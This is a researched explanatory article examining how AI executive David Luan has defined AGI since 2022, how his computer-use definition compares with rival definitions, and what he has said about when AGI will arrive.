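# David Luan's definition of AGI and his timelines for reaching it

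## David Luan's career and how he has defined AGI since 2022

David Luan is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and executive who has led teams at OpenAI, Google and Amazon and co-founded the start-up Adept. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI as broadly capable as a person, though people disagree about what exactly would count. Since 2022, Luan has promoted a definition of AGI as, roughly, a model that can do anything useful a person does on a computer. He has also forecast when AGI will arrive. The meaning of those forecasts depends on his definition, whose wording has changed over the years.

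In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, Luan told the journalist Alex Heath (2025) that he ran research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020. His teams built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. He then led Google's work on LLMs. These models had learned a great deal but could not act on it. In *David Luan* (2025), an episode of Redpoint's podcast Unsupervised Learning, he recalled that a model asked to order a pizza would play the part of a Domino's employee. He wanted an agent, a system that takes a goal and carries out the many steps needed to reach it.

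Luan started Adept in January 2022 to try to build one. His co-founders Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped invent the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most LLMs, as Emerging Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) reported. In 2024 Amazon hired Luan and other Adept leaders and licensed the company's technology. According to GeekWire, he led Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco and left in February 2026; the lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for agents that work in web browsers. Amazon closed the San Francisco team in July 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*.

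### "In front of a computer": the 2022 wording

Adept came out of secrecy in April 2022. Its launch post, quoted in *Import AI 293* (Clark, 2022), promised a product that "helps people get things done in front of their computer", using programs they already had, such as Photoshop and Airtable. On the day of the launch, Motamedi (2022), one of Adept's investors, called this approach the "most tractable definition of, and path to, AGI" in *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*. Luan was still calling his definition tractable three years later.

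Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), the post that introduced the company's first large model, gave a proper definition in September. It described the "clearest framing of general intelligence" as a system that can do "anything a human can do in front of a ...". The model fell far short of that. It was a Transformer connected to a Chrome extension, which gave it a custom rendering of the web page and let it click, type and scroll. In sped-up videos, it responded to one typed sentence by doing a job in Salesforce (a program for customer records) that would take a person ten or more clicks. It also worked in a spreadsheet and carried a task from one program to another. This was an early form of computer use, in which a model operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

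The most important word in the 2022 wording is "anything". Luan told Emerging Tech Brew that Adept's product would differ from robotic process automation, in which a company has its workers document a workflow and then pays for custom software to repeat it. Such software can process invoices for one company, checking each bill against the original order and entering the amount and due date in the accounting software. But it can handle only a few invoice layouts, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A system that met Adept's wording would process invoices in whatever software a company used, and would also do everything else a person can do at a computer, including playing online chess and booking holidays. On a strict reading, a model that fails at any one of these tasks does not meet the definition.

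In October 2022 Luan distinguished "general intelligence" from AGI, a distinction that no longer appears in his account. The analyst Aaron Back (2022) summarised the conversation in *How Adept AI Is Building General Intelligence to Enhance Human Performance*, but left out how Luan said the two differ. According to the summary, Luan said general intelligence means that you, the user, can do anything you can put into words. He described it as an interface for every knowledge worker (someone whose job consists mostly of handling information) and said that the aim was not to replace people. He may have meant that general intelligence is something a person and a machine achieve together, while AGI is a machine that achieves it alone, but this is a guess from context.

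The gloss also changes which tasks count. "Enter this week's bills and flag the odd ones" counts because the clerk can say it, but a feel for which supplier tends to bill twice would count only once the clerk could explain it.

### A model that can do the work, or learn it

By March 2024 Luan was using the term AGI without the distinction. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he said he disliked definitions that involve replacing people, such as OpenAI's, and preferred "a model that can do anything a human can do on a computer". As in his definition from the time of ACT-1, the model must do the invoice clerk's whole job, and every other job too. Luan now also used the definition to argue for a research programme. He argued that people use computers to reach goals that take many steps, so a model that does what they do has to be an agent, by which he meant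 something that takes a goal and gets the whole workflow done correctly in as few steps as possible.

The wording of February 2025 contains a real change. On Unsupervised Learning Luan defined AGI as a model that can do "anything useful that a human does on a computer", and called this one part of the definition. (Transcripts of his interviews are machine-made, so the move from "can do" to "does" carries no weight. "Useful" is safer ground, because he returned to the idea repeatedly in that interview and the next.)

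The word "useful" excludes online chess and a fair amount of what clerks do on computers, such as copying figures into a second spreadsheet that nobody reads. It still includes invoice processing. The narrower test is easier to pass and closer to what most people care about, but somebody has to decide which tasks are useful, and Luan has not offered a list. His clearest hint came in August 2025, when he told Heath that the interesting question was how much of "the space of all useful knowledge worker tasks" agents could do. That would exclude most of what people do on computers for fun, though it is less clear whether it would include a task that matters to one person but has no commercial value.

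The other part of Luan's February 2025 definition concerns how quickly a model learns. He said he also liked the idea of a model that can learn to do a thing "as fast as a human can, like a generalist human can". A model trained on a million simulated invoices until it stopped making mistakes would pass the first test on invoices, but its score would be very little evidence of how it would handle a company that approves payments by an unfamiliar rule. To apply the learning test, one would put the model in that company alongside a capable new employee with no background in accounting, give both of them software that neither had used, and measure how long each took to get the invoices right. A model that could not process any invoices at first might still pass if it learned to do so as quickly as the employee.

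Adept had advertised a modest version of this ability in 2022, when it claimed that ACT-1 could correct a mistake after one piece of human feedback. But Luan's definition of AGI depends on learning speed, and he did not say what unit to measure it in. A person might learn the invoice job in three days from a few dozen examples. A lab can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the model might also take three days but need a hundred thousand attempts. Whether it has learned "as fast" depends on whether one counts days or examples. In the same interview, Luan said the milestone he was watching for in agents was a training recipe that would let him hand over any task, come back some days later, and find the agent succeeding at it every time. This suggests that he counts in days. The milestone is also easier to meet than the learning test, because it allows the lab to keep training the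 model on the task, whereas the new employee has to learn on the job.

Luan also left it unclear whether a model must pass both tests. He introduced them as two parts of one definition, but a moment later spoke of "either of those", as if one would be enough. A model with very broad training might do nearly every useful task and still learn new ones slowly. Such a model would be AGI only if passing one test is enough.

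### "Help a human do"

In August 2025 Heath asked Luan whether his idea of AGI had changed since his time at OpenAI. Luan said the first and most important milestone was a model that could "help a human do anything they want to do on ...", at which point he would say "we're basically there".

Helping with a job is a weaker requirement than doing it. A model could read each invoice, fill in the entry and leave the clerk to approve it, so that the clerk finishes the pile in a quarter of the time. The model would have helped, but it would not have done the job, because the clerk would still check every line and be responsible for the result. Taken literally, "help" has no lower limit, so even a program that only read the totals off the PDFs would qualify. Luan had more than this in mind. In the same answer he talked about delegating a large part of each day's work to AI, and soon afterwards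 about agents doing useful tasks "for you".

The difference between helping with a task and doing it matters most when a model makes mistakes. Invoice processing was one of Adept's early uses, and Luan told Unsupervised Learning that if an agent deletes a third of your QuickBooks entries one time in seven, you will never use it again. His numbers were illustrative, but no version of his definition includes a success rate. A model that processes invoices properly six times out of seven "can do" invoices in the sense that it often does them. It could even help a clerk who caught the errors before they did any damage, but no company would let it handle the accounts alone. Luan told Heath that the end state of his work at Amazon was a system 99% reliable at all sorts of knowledge work. It seems fair to apply that figure to the definition, in which case "do" means "do without supervision" and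 the 2024 and August 2025 wordings differ greatly.

In another respect, the August 2025 wording is the broader one, because it refers to what people want to do, which can go beyond what they are able to do. As an example of a true agent, Luan described a system connected to a laboratory that would read the literature on a receptor, propose an experiment, run it on the lab's machines and keep going until it found a molecule that binds. A chemist may want to find such a molecule and never manage it. The work is also done "on a computer" only in the sense that a computer controls the instruments.

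Luan does not seem to have lowered his bar for AGI between 2024 and 2025. Adept's launch post already used the phrase "helps people" in April 2022. That July, Luan told Kahn (2022), in *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta*, that the software should be "a universal teammate", a phrase he was still using in 2025. In the Latent Space interview, he gave the "can do" definition of AGI and also described Adept's goal as an agent to "help humans do anything a human does on a computer". He seems to move between "can do" and "help" without treating them as different.

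He had a practical reason, as well as a moral one, for describing AI as helping people. He argued in that interview that a company that sets out to assist people always works on tasks slightly too hard for its current model, so its customers keep correcting the model, and those corrections become training data that helps it learn to do the tasks itself. This explains his wording, but the definition is still ambiguous for anyone trying to decide whether AGI has arrived, since a model could help with tasks well before it could do them on its own.

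### Why the computer

Luan gave most of his reasons for this definition to Latent Space. One is that a computer provides what researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) call an environment, a setting in which a model can act, see the result and try again. An LLM does not come with a goal to maximise, but placing it in a copy of some accounting software with a stack of invoices gives it a goal, a set of possible actions and an outcome that someone can check. His lab at Amazon later built many such environments.

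Another reason for an agent to work through the screen is that not all software has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands through which other programs can operate it directly. Where an API exists, an agent should use it, and Luan called that the easy part. But he reckoned that the number of workflows in which every step has an API is "pretty close to zero". The clerk's email program and accounting package may both have one while the supplier's ordering website does not, which would stop an agent that depends on APIs but not one that reads the screen and clicks. Luan compared the screen-based agent to a humanoid robot. Given unlimited time, engineers would design a different body for each job, but buildings and tools already suit the human shape, so a humanoid robot can start work without anyone rebuilding them. An agent that works through the screen can also learn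 from recordings of people doing the same thing, unlike an agent confined to private APIs.

Luan said that most of the economic value of models that handle images as well as text would come from knowledge work, which is why Adept favored charts, tables, invoices and receipts over photographs of cats and dogs when training its models. He was keen on robotics but less drawn to it as a business, because it looked to him more like simply replacing workers.

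These are good reasons for an AI company to work on computer use, but weaker reasons to equate computer use with general intelligence. Progress may be quick because software is a convenient training ground, but that is little evidence that the result would be as capable as a person in general. The claim about APIs was an experienced builder's estimate, not a count. The definition also suited Luan's employers, since Adept sold agents that operate business software and Amazon hired him to build more of them. These objections don't make the definition a bad one. It is far more concrete than "as capable as a person", and one can at least imagine testing a model against it.

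Luan's own expectations make his definition harder to test. He told Latent Space that agents would become a new layer on top of existing programs, much as Windows once sat on top of typed commands, and that most people would seldom open the programs underneath. Jobs would shift from carrying out tasks to deciding which tasks are worth doing. If he is right, what a human does on a computer will change as agents improve, and in a few years clerks may not enter invoices at all. A fair test would have to use the list of tasks as of a fixed date, and Luan has not named one.

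## How his definition differs from others, and the objections to it

Luan offered his definition as an alternative to the one he had worked under at OpenAI, whose 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Luan thinks this wording assumes that AI will replace workers. Others define AGI by self-improvement, by percentiles of human skill or by tests of mental ability, and a system that meets one definition can fail the rest.

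### Four rivals

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) credits the charter's wording with two advantages. Markets already put prices on work, so nobody has to decide from scratch which tasks count. The wording also depends on a system's results, not on how the system gets them. The paper objects that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. A system might also be able to do valuable work but never do any because the law or public opinion prevents it.

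Luan's complaint is different. He told Latent Space that the charter's definition carries an "implicit view of the world" about the role of people, and that he did not expect AGI to come about through replacement. To Heath he called it an "almost doomer North Star", meaning a goal for people who expect AI to end badly. Morris and colleagues also describe the charter's threshold as one of "labor replacement". The words "highly autonomous" seem to rule out a system that needs a person beside it. But a system could outperform people at a job without employers dismissing anyone.

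On a press call for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, in Heath's paraphrase, that he now thought of AGI as a model that can improve itself. There is a good case for watching this ability above all others, because a model that can do the research needed to build a better model could in time gain whatever skills it lacks, and the other milestones might follow quickly. Luan's answer was "to what end, right?" He said he found self-improvement interesting as a scientist but did not personally care about it, and would rather build the most useful form of the technology and put it in everybody's hands.

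That answer addresses what AI is for, but it does not show that self-improvement is a poor sign of what is coming. The two definitions also overlap more than the exchange suggests. People do most AI research on computers, so a model that could do anything useful a person does on a computer could do that research too. The reverse does not hold, at least at first, because a model might be excellent at designing training runs but very bad at processing invoices.

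Morris and colleagues use levels of AGI instead of a single threshold, and grade performance and generality separately. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the skill, so a model's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level as a general system, a model has to reach that level on most non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills. In September 2023 the group rated ChatGPT only "Emerging", the level below Competent, because it matched skilled adults at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. They placed the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional and thought Competent best matched many other definitions.

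This scheme is attractive because two people who disagree about whether a model "is AGI" could still agree on its percentile. But the group concedes that nobody can assign the levels unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which Luan's definition also lacks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply a set of tests. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The tests cover ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. Testing the abilities separately makes it harder for strength in one to hide weakness in another.

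GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. In August 2026 the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still listed scores for only these two models.

Two months before the paper came out, Luan made a complaint that applies to its approach. He told Heath that AI benchmarks had become a matter of "people studying for the exam", like early digital camera makers competing on megapixels, which were a poor guide to the quality of the photographs. He wanted to count useful office tasks instead. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree in part, since they describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. Their tests also include skills that accounting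 work does not require, such as keeping a musical beat.

### One office system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system does all routine office software work without supervision. It processes invoices, books travel, updates customer records and assembles the monthly report, but it cannot learn a new trade and does not control any robots.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
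| OpenAI's charter | No | It is autonomous, but routine office work is not most of the work that people pay for |
| Altman's self-improvement | No | It cannot take up AI research |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | No | It cannot learn new skills, so it is a good narrow system |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It would lose marks for learning new procedures, and probably for hearing |
| Luan, "anything useful" | No, unless "useful" means routine | People also design circuits and draft contracts on computers |
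| Luan, learning speed | No | A generalist person could learn the new trade |
| Luan, "help a human do anything" | Perhaps | It could do some part of almost any project |

The system's lack of a robot matters only under the charter's definition, and even there it is not decisive. Its inability to learn counts against it far more. Luan's August 2025 wording is the only definition it might meet, and only on a generous reading. The system would help an engineer designing a bridge with emails, timesheets and permit forms, but not with the load calculations. Luan would probably not call that AGI, since he wants a "universal teammate", but someone else could do so based on his wording alone.

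### Whose skills, which tasks, how reliably

"Anything a human does" could mean anything that some human does, or only what a typical person does. People design microchips, read X-rays and argue tax cases at their computers, but no single person does all of these. Under the first reading, a model has to match specialists in every field, which makes it more capable than any person who has ever lived. The second reading sets a far lower bar, since a typical person cannot design a chip. Morris and colleagues call this the problem of "which people?" and settle it with their percentiles. Hendrycks and colleagues settle it by choosing one well-educated adult as the standard and expressly rejecting the combined skills of all such adults.

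Luan's examples suggest the demanding reading. The training environments he described to Heath covered computer-aided design, medical records and accounting. He also told Unsupervised Learning that specialised models would exist for policy reasons, such as a bank's need to keep its traders' information away from its investment bankers, rather than technical ones. That suggests he thinks one model could do all the specialists' work. But he has not said whether it must equal an average radiologist or the best one. His learning-speed test avoids this question, because a model could pass it without starting out as an expert in anything, as long as it became one as fast as a generalist person does. This is only a partial answer, though, because Luan left it unclear whether a model must pass that test.

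Luan doesn't say exactly which tasks count as "useful", but his practice at Adept gives some idea. He told Latent Space that when customers needed a task that Adept's agent could not do, the company turned the task into a test and worked on it until the agent passed. By that standard, a task is useful if a customer asks for it. This is sensible for a business and much better grounded than an academic exam. It also brings his definition close to the "economically valuable work" of the charter he dislikes, and leaves out useful things that nobody pays for, such as sorting a dead relative's photographs.

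Luan has given a reliability target for his products but no threshold for AGI. He told Latent Space about an Adept workflow that sent out real trucks, where an agent that works 60% of the time would waste money and send drivers on pointless trips. How strict his later figure of 99% is depends on whether it applies to single steps or whole workflows. He told Heath that one Nova Act customer had automated a software-testing workflow of 93 steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes the whole workflow without a mistake in 0.99⁹³ of its runs, or about 39%. To complete 99% of runs, it could make only about one error in 9,300 steps. Luan spoke of 99% reliability at "tasks", which favours the stricter reading.

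A single percentage also doesn't show what happens in the remaining cases. Luan said that when Adept's agent failed, it often simply stopped, and a person took over. A model that stops on one invoice in twenty may be more useful than one that silently pays the wrong supplier one time in a hundred. A fairer pass mark might be the error rate of the people who now do the job. Morris and colleagues quote a similar proposal from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition includes reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

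The most obvious omission from Luan's definition is physical work. The definitions by Morris and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues also leave it out. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it in its own definition, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Luan expects robots to come after software agents. He told Latent Space that imitating recorded robot behaviour was "just going to work", and told Heath he saw no reason why training in simulated offices would not carry over to robotics. On Unsupervised Learning he argued that software agents let researchers tackle some of the hard problems cheaply before they pay for real machines. When Amazon announced his lab, it said the agents would act in "the digital and physical worlds".

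These forecasts are about robots, and they don't explain why a general intelligence could do without physical skills. In Luan's own example of a working agent, Amazon's assistant Alexa Plus can respond to a broken toilet by opening a browser and booking a plumber through the website Thumbtack, but the plumber still has to come and fix it. AGI in Luan's sense could therefore arrive without changing plumbers' work much, so a forecast of it doesn't cover all work.

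### Helping and replacing

Luan rejected the charter's definition mainly because he wanted AI to help people. But a model that can do any useful computer task can help a clerk or replace one, and the employer decides which. Morris and colleagues treat how much autonomy people give a system as a separate question from what the system can do.

Luan's evidence for a happier outcome comes from Adept's customers. He told Latent Space that the workers who did the jobs were the most excited about the agents, because they went from doing everything, including the tedious parts, to being supervisors. Tasks that a worker once did one after another now ran at the same time. The worker could click into any task to see what the agent had done, and took over the ones where it had failed. Luan saw this first-hand, but he was selling the product, and he gave no figures on how staff numbers changed.

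His account also depends on the agent failing fairly often. Suppose ten clerks process a thousand invoices a week and an agent comes to handle 90% of them. The remaining hundred are about one clerk's work at the old pace, plus some time for supervision. The company can keep all ten clerks and process several times as many invoices, or process the same number with two or three clerks. If the agent handles 99%, only ten difficult invoices are left each week. The clerks who remain may well all be supervisors, and happier for it, but we can't infer from this how many will remain.

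Full automation does not always replace people. Alessio Fanelli, one of the podcast's hosts, mentioned a company whose agents do the work of security analysts for firms that cannot find any to hire. Luan replied to the idea of complete automation by arguing that a company improves its model faster by assisting people and learning from their corrections. That is plausible while some tasks are still too hard for the model, but it no longer applies once a model meets his definition of AGI, because no useful computer task would then be too hard for it.

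People might still be in demand for other reasons. Luan told Unsupervised Learning that human relationships would matter even in a world with AGI, and that knowing the customer would be worth more than controlling a model. This is a better argument for his view because it does not depend on the model's weaknesses, though it probably applies more to a salesperson than to an invoice clerk. His view also fits badly with his reluctance to go into robotics on the grounds that it replaces workers. A warehouse worker could supervise robots just as a clerk supervises software, and Luan did not explain why software would help workers but robots would replace them.

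### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company itself made no official claim to have reached AGI.

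The reports of the launch do not specify which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's recent statement of its aims, repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but does not define AGI. Axios reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. This bears on Altman's idea of self-improvement, but it is some way short of a model that improves itself, since people still ran the project.

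The demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra came closest to Luan's definition. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use first among the fields where the model leads. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said the model could lay out a circuit board, animate a car transmission and draft a tax return from a wage statement, working directly in the software people use. In 2022, Adept had shown its model entering records in Salesforce.

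The demonstrations cover an impressive range of useful things that people do on computers, but they do not settle whether Astra meets Luan's definition. They show that a model can do a job, not how often it gets the job right. The tax return was a draft, which a person would presumably check before filing. Someone who wants help with a tax return might accept that as AGI, while an accountant who has to answer for every figure might not.

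## What he has said about when AGI will arrive

Luan does not seem to have named a year in which he expects AGI. He has called it near, in increasingly strong terms, and two ranges are linked to his name. The first, one to two years, dates from November 2023 and appears without attribution on a podcast's web page. The second, two to five years, dates from August 2025, and he gave it only as a conditional. His firmest dated forecast is for a step towards AGI.

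| Date | Forecast | How firm | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2022 | No forecast of AGI | – | None |
| November 2023 | AGI that can manage and prioritise work | "Could potentially"; speaker not named | November 2024 to November 2025 |
| November 2023 | Agents that act as a chief of staff | "Could"; speaker not named | By November 2028 |
| March 2024 | AGI, on his definition, is "super tractable" | Confident | None |
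| February 2025 | AGI is "really not super far away" | Given as his personal view | None |
| August 2025 | AGI in two to five years | Conditional ("if you believe") | August 2027 to August 2030 |
| August 2025 | A breakthrough in training agents | "Honestly, I think" | By August 2026 |
| February 2026 | AGI is "so close" | Taken for granted | None |

### Before 2025

In September 2022, Luan and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang discussed large models on stage with Motamedi (2022), in *Words into Action*. Luan said it was "still so incredibly early", but he was talking about how much companies had yet to do with these models, so we can learn little from the remark about his view of AGI. His one dated prediction was that within "the next couple years" every developer would have about the same quantity and quality of text to train on, and the question would be where to go next. When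 Motamedi asked at the end what might be possible in a few years, Luan talked about models for every kind of human knowledge and about robots, but didn't say when he expected them.

Back's summary of the October 2022 interview at Oracle CloudWorld also gives no date for AGI. It describes general intelligence "eventually" displacing the graphical interface of windows and icons, but gives no date for that either.

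The first numerical estimate comes from the November 2023 page for *Exploring AI's Pace of Evolution, AGI's Future, and Data Dominance* (2023), an episode of This Week in Startups in which the investor Jason Calacanis interviewed Luan. According to the page's key points, AGI could be as little as one to two years away, though only as a system for managing and prioritising work, and people might take longer to trust its recommendations. Within five years, agents might do roughly what a chief of staff does, suggesting actions to executives and managing what they focus on.

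These key points read like an automatic summary, so the estimate may have been Luan's, or Calacanis may have proposed it and Luan may have gone along with it. The AGI described is also limited. A model could correctly tell an accounts manager to chase one supplier before paying another without being able to process either invoice. Under Adept's own definition from the year before, that would not have been general intelligence. Managing and prioritising work is also much of what a chief of staff does, so it is odd that one forecast is two years and the other five. The difference may reflect the time executives would need to learn to trust the model.

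If the one-to-two-year estimate was Luan's, it was too early by his own account. That period ended in November 2025, and three months later he was still writing that AGI was close.

By March 2024 he was calling his definition of AGI "super tractable" on Latent Space, but he gave no date for reaching it. A tractable problem is one that people know how to work on, though it can still take decades to solve. He also recalled an old argument with a Berkeley professor who believed that building AGI would take as much computation as evolution had used. Luan thought that training on what people already know was a giant shortcut. If he is right, there is one less reason to expect a very long wait. The only timescale he mentioned was for products. He expected the biggest gains over "the next couple of years" to come from developing the model and the product together, using customer feedback.

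### "Not super far away"

Luan's first clear statement in his own voice came in February 2025, when Jacob Efron, the host of Unsupervised Learning, asked whether a new start-up like Adept could still succeed against the big AI companies. Luan said he had "a huge amount of uncertainty on this one", which seems to refer to the question about start-ups. He then said that AGI was "really not super far away", gave his two-part definition, and said that either part was "really not that far away". He added that society would be slow to put the technology to use.

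Two other passages in the interview narrow this down slightly. When Efron asked about reliable agents, the conversation turned to self-driving cars, which had managed a mostly automated drive across the country in 1995 and were still not finished 30 years later. The transcript appears to run host and guest together here, so the comparison may have been Efron's. Luan thought agents would take less time because researchers now had the right tools, but that only rules out a wait until about 2055. He also said he did not believe that one could run the methods of the day on "the cluster from two years from now" and have everything work. So he was not predicting that extra computing power alone would produce AGI by early 2027. He thought it needed more research, which he judged manageable.

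Luan's public remarks don't make clear how much more research he thinks AGI needs. Shortly before the launch of Nova Act in March 2025, he told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". In August he told Heath that he had joined Amazon to work on the "four crucial remaining research problems left to AGI", each of which would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He did not list the four. They may all be parts of the agent problem, which would make the two remarks consistent, but "last missing piece" makes the remaining work sound much smaller.

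### "Two to five years"

The best-known range comes from the same conversation with Heath, in which Luan explained why Amazon let his lab run much like a start-up. "If you believe" that AGI is "two to five years away", he said, then there is little time and a lab has to move fast, regardless of who is getting more bullish or more bearish.

Luan probably took two to five years to be the range of informed opinion and did not disagree with it, since he is unlikely to have picked numbers he found absurd. But his argument works equally well at both ends of the range, and he did not say where his own estimate fell or whether it fell within the range at all, so it would be a mistake to report that he predicts AGI by 2030. If he was describing informed opinion, the range is also less precise than it looks, because the people whose opinions it covers do not share a definition of AGI. One person might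 expect a model that helps with office work in two years, while another expects a machine that outperforms every scientist in five.

Some of his other predictions that day suggest that he did not expect AGI to take over everything. He thought the next five years would bring six or seven new kinds of AI product, as important as chatbots and coding assistants, that nobody had yet worked out. When Heath asked whether AI researchers were building their own replacements and would become fewer, Luan said the field would "definitely" expand, although the best-funded projects would have room for only a limited number of people. That answer seems to fit the idea of AGI as a "universal teammate" much better than an expectation that machines would outdo all human researchers by 2027.

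He was far more definite about his own lab's work. His team was building a large collection of "gyms", simulated workplaces where an agent practises tasks and receives a score. He hoped that reinforcement learning (RL) across enough of them would lead to a "GPT for RL agents moment". He seems to have meant a general jump in what agents can do, like the one GPT brought for text. Heath asked whether that was two years away, or one. "Honestly, I think we're sub one year", Luan said, adding that he had a team on every step of the problem and that things were "just starting to work".

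That puts the deadline in August 2026. Unlike the two-to-five-year range, this is an unconditional, first-person forecast about work that Luan directed. People who run a project usually know more about it than outsiders do, but they also tend to underestimate how long it will take. Luan never said what would count as success, so it will be hard to judge at the time whether a "GPT moment" has happened, even if it is easy to recognise years later.

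### Leaving Amazon

Luan announced his departure on LinkedIn in February 2026. GeekWire quotes him as writing that "With AGI so close", he had decided to spend all his time on "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities", and that he had "a bet for what's next". CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* also quotes him saying that leaving "wasn't an easy decision" and that he was excited to "swing at the next idea". He gave the closeness of AGI as a reason for changing jobs but did not argue that it was close.

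The post is a little puzzling given his earlier remarks. If agents were the last missing piece, it is not obvious why AI would need new capabilities eleven months later. Either he thought the agent problem was under control or he had decided that something else was missing too. He was also leaving behind the computing power that had drawn him to Amazon. Adept had raised $450 million, and he had told Heath that anyone without the largest clusters would have to give up on the frontier. But he had also argued that every change in how labs train models gives newcomers an opening, because the leaders have built everything around the old method. If he is betting on another such change, leaving makes sense by his own reasoning.

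In July 2026 Amazon closed the San Francisco site that he had led. The team had peaked at about 80 people, GeekWire reported, and more than a dozen of those who came from Adept had already left. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* treated the closure as a sign that the company had given up on building the smartest models. Amazon disputed that and said its frontier research would continue under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. The closure does not prove that the research had failed, since companies close labs for many reasons and customers could still use Nova Act. But Luan had based his "sub one year" forecast on the progress of particular teams in that lab, and Amazon closed it eleven months after he made the forecast.

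As of early December 2026, Luan does not appear to have announced a new company or made another public forecast about AGI.

### Whether his timeline changed

The midpoint of the November 2023 estimate is May 2025, and the midpoint of the August 2025 range is February 2029, which is a shift of three years and nine months in 21 months. It would be unfair to treat this as a large slip in Luan's own forecasts, because one range has no named speaker and the other is conditional.

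His tone did change, from "super tractable" to "not super far away" to "so close", but he may not have changed his mind, because a fixed date gets closer each year. Suppose he has believed since early 2025 that AGI will arrive between August 2027 and August 2030. In February 2025 that was two and a half to five and a half years away, which fits "not super far away". A year later it was one and a half to four and a half years away, which many people would call close.

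The changes in his definition make the estimates even harder to compare. The 2023 estimate was for a system that manages and prioritises work, the February 2025 remark was about one that does useful tasks or learns to do them, and by August the system only had to help with them. The LinkedIn post does not define AGI. Luan could therefore have given a shorter timeline because he required less of AGI, without becoming more optimistic about the technology, though he probably did not do this on purpose.

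He also had something to gain from a short timeline each time he spoke. At Adept he was raising money and selling agents. At Amazon he was competing for a small pool of researchers, and he used the interview with Heath to recommend small teams with a lot of computing power, like his own. The LinkedIn post advertised a new venture to people who might join or fund it. None of this makes him wrong, and he sometimes spoke against his own interests. He talked openly about how often agents failed and how slowly society would adopt AGI. When he predicted on Unsupervised Learning that start-ups would help to speed up adoption, he added that he was "obviously biased". Although other executives have named an early year for AGI, which attracts attention, he did not.

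### Other forecasts from 2026

Two groups that forecast AI professionally published much more specific estimates in 2026, and they disagree by about two decades.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Luan told Heath that he did not much care about self-improving AI, so he would not choose the first milestone. The second is at least as demanding as most readings of his definition, and the group gives it roughly even odds of arriving by about the early end of the two-to-five-year range. The group is therefore more bullish than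 Luan has been in public, at least when he has given numbers.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a milestone that looks more like Luan's. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

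Some of the gap between those dates and 2027–2030 could come from the wording. The institute's standard is higher than the ordinary reading of Luan's, because matching a typical accountant is easier than beating nine accountants in ten. The word "every" matters even more, since a single occupation that AI has not mastered can delay the date. Some mainly non-physical jobs also include work away from a computer, which Luan's definition does not cover. A barrister, for example, has to persuade a jury in person. But Luan has left unclear whether a model must equal the best specialists. If it must, his standard is higher than the institute's in their fields.

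The two groups' definitions don't explain their disagreement, because matching top experts is a harder standard than reaching the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project expects AI to meet it some twenty years sooner. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since the institute polled its panel in April and May, before six months of rapid advances. Most of it seems to be a real disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and Luan is much closer to the AI Futures Project on that question. Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had already reached AGI. If he was right, even the early end of the range Luan mentioned was about a year too late.

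## Why he thinks AGI is near, and what the evidence shows

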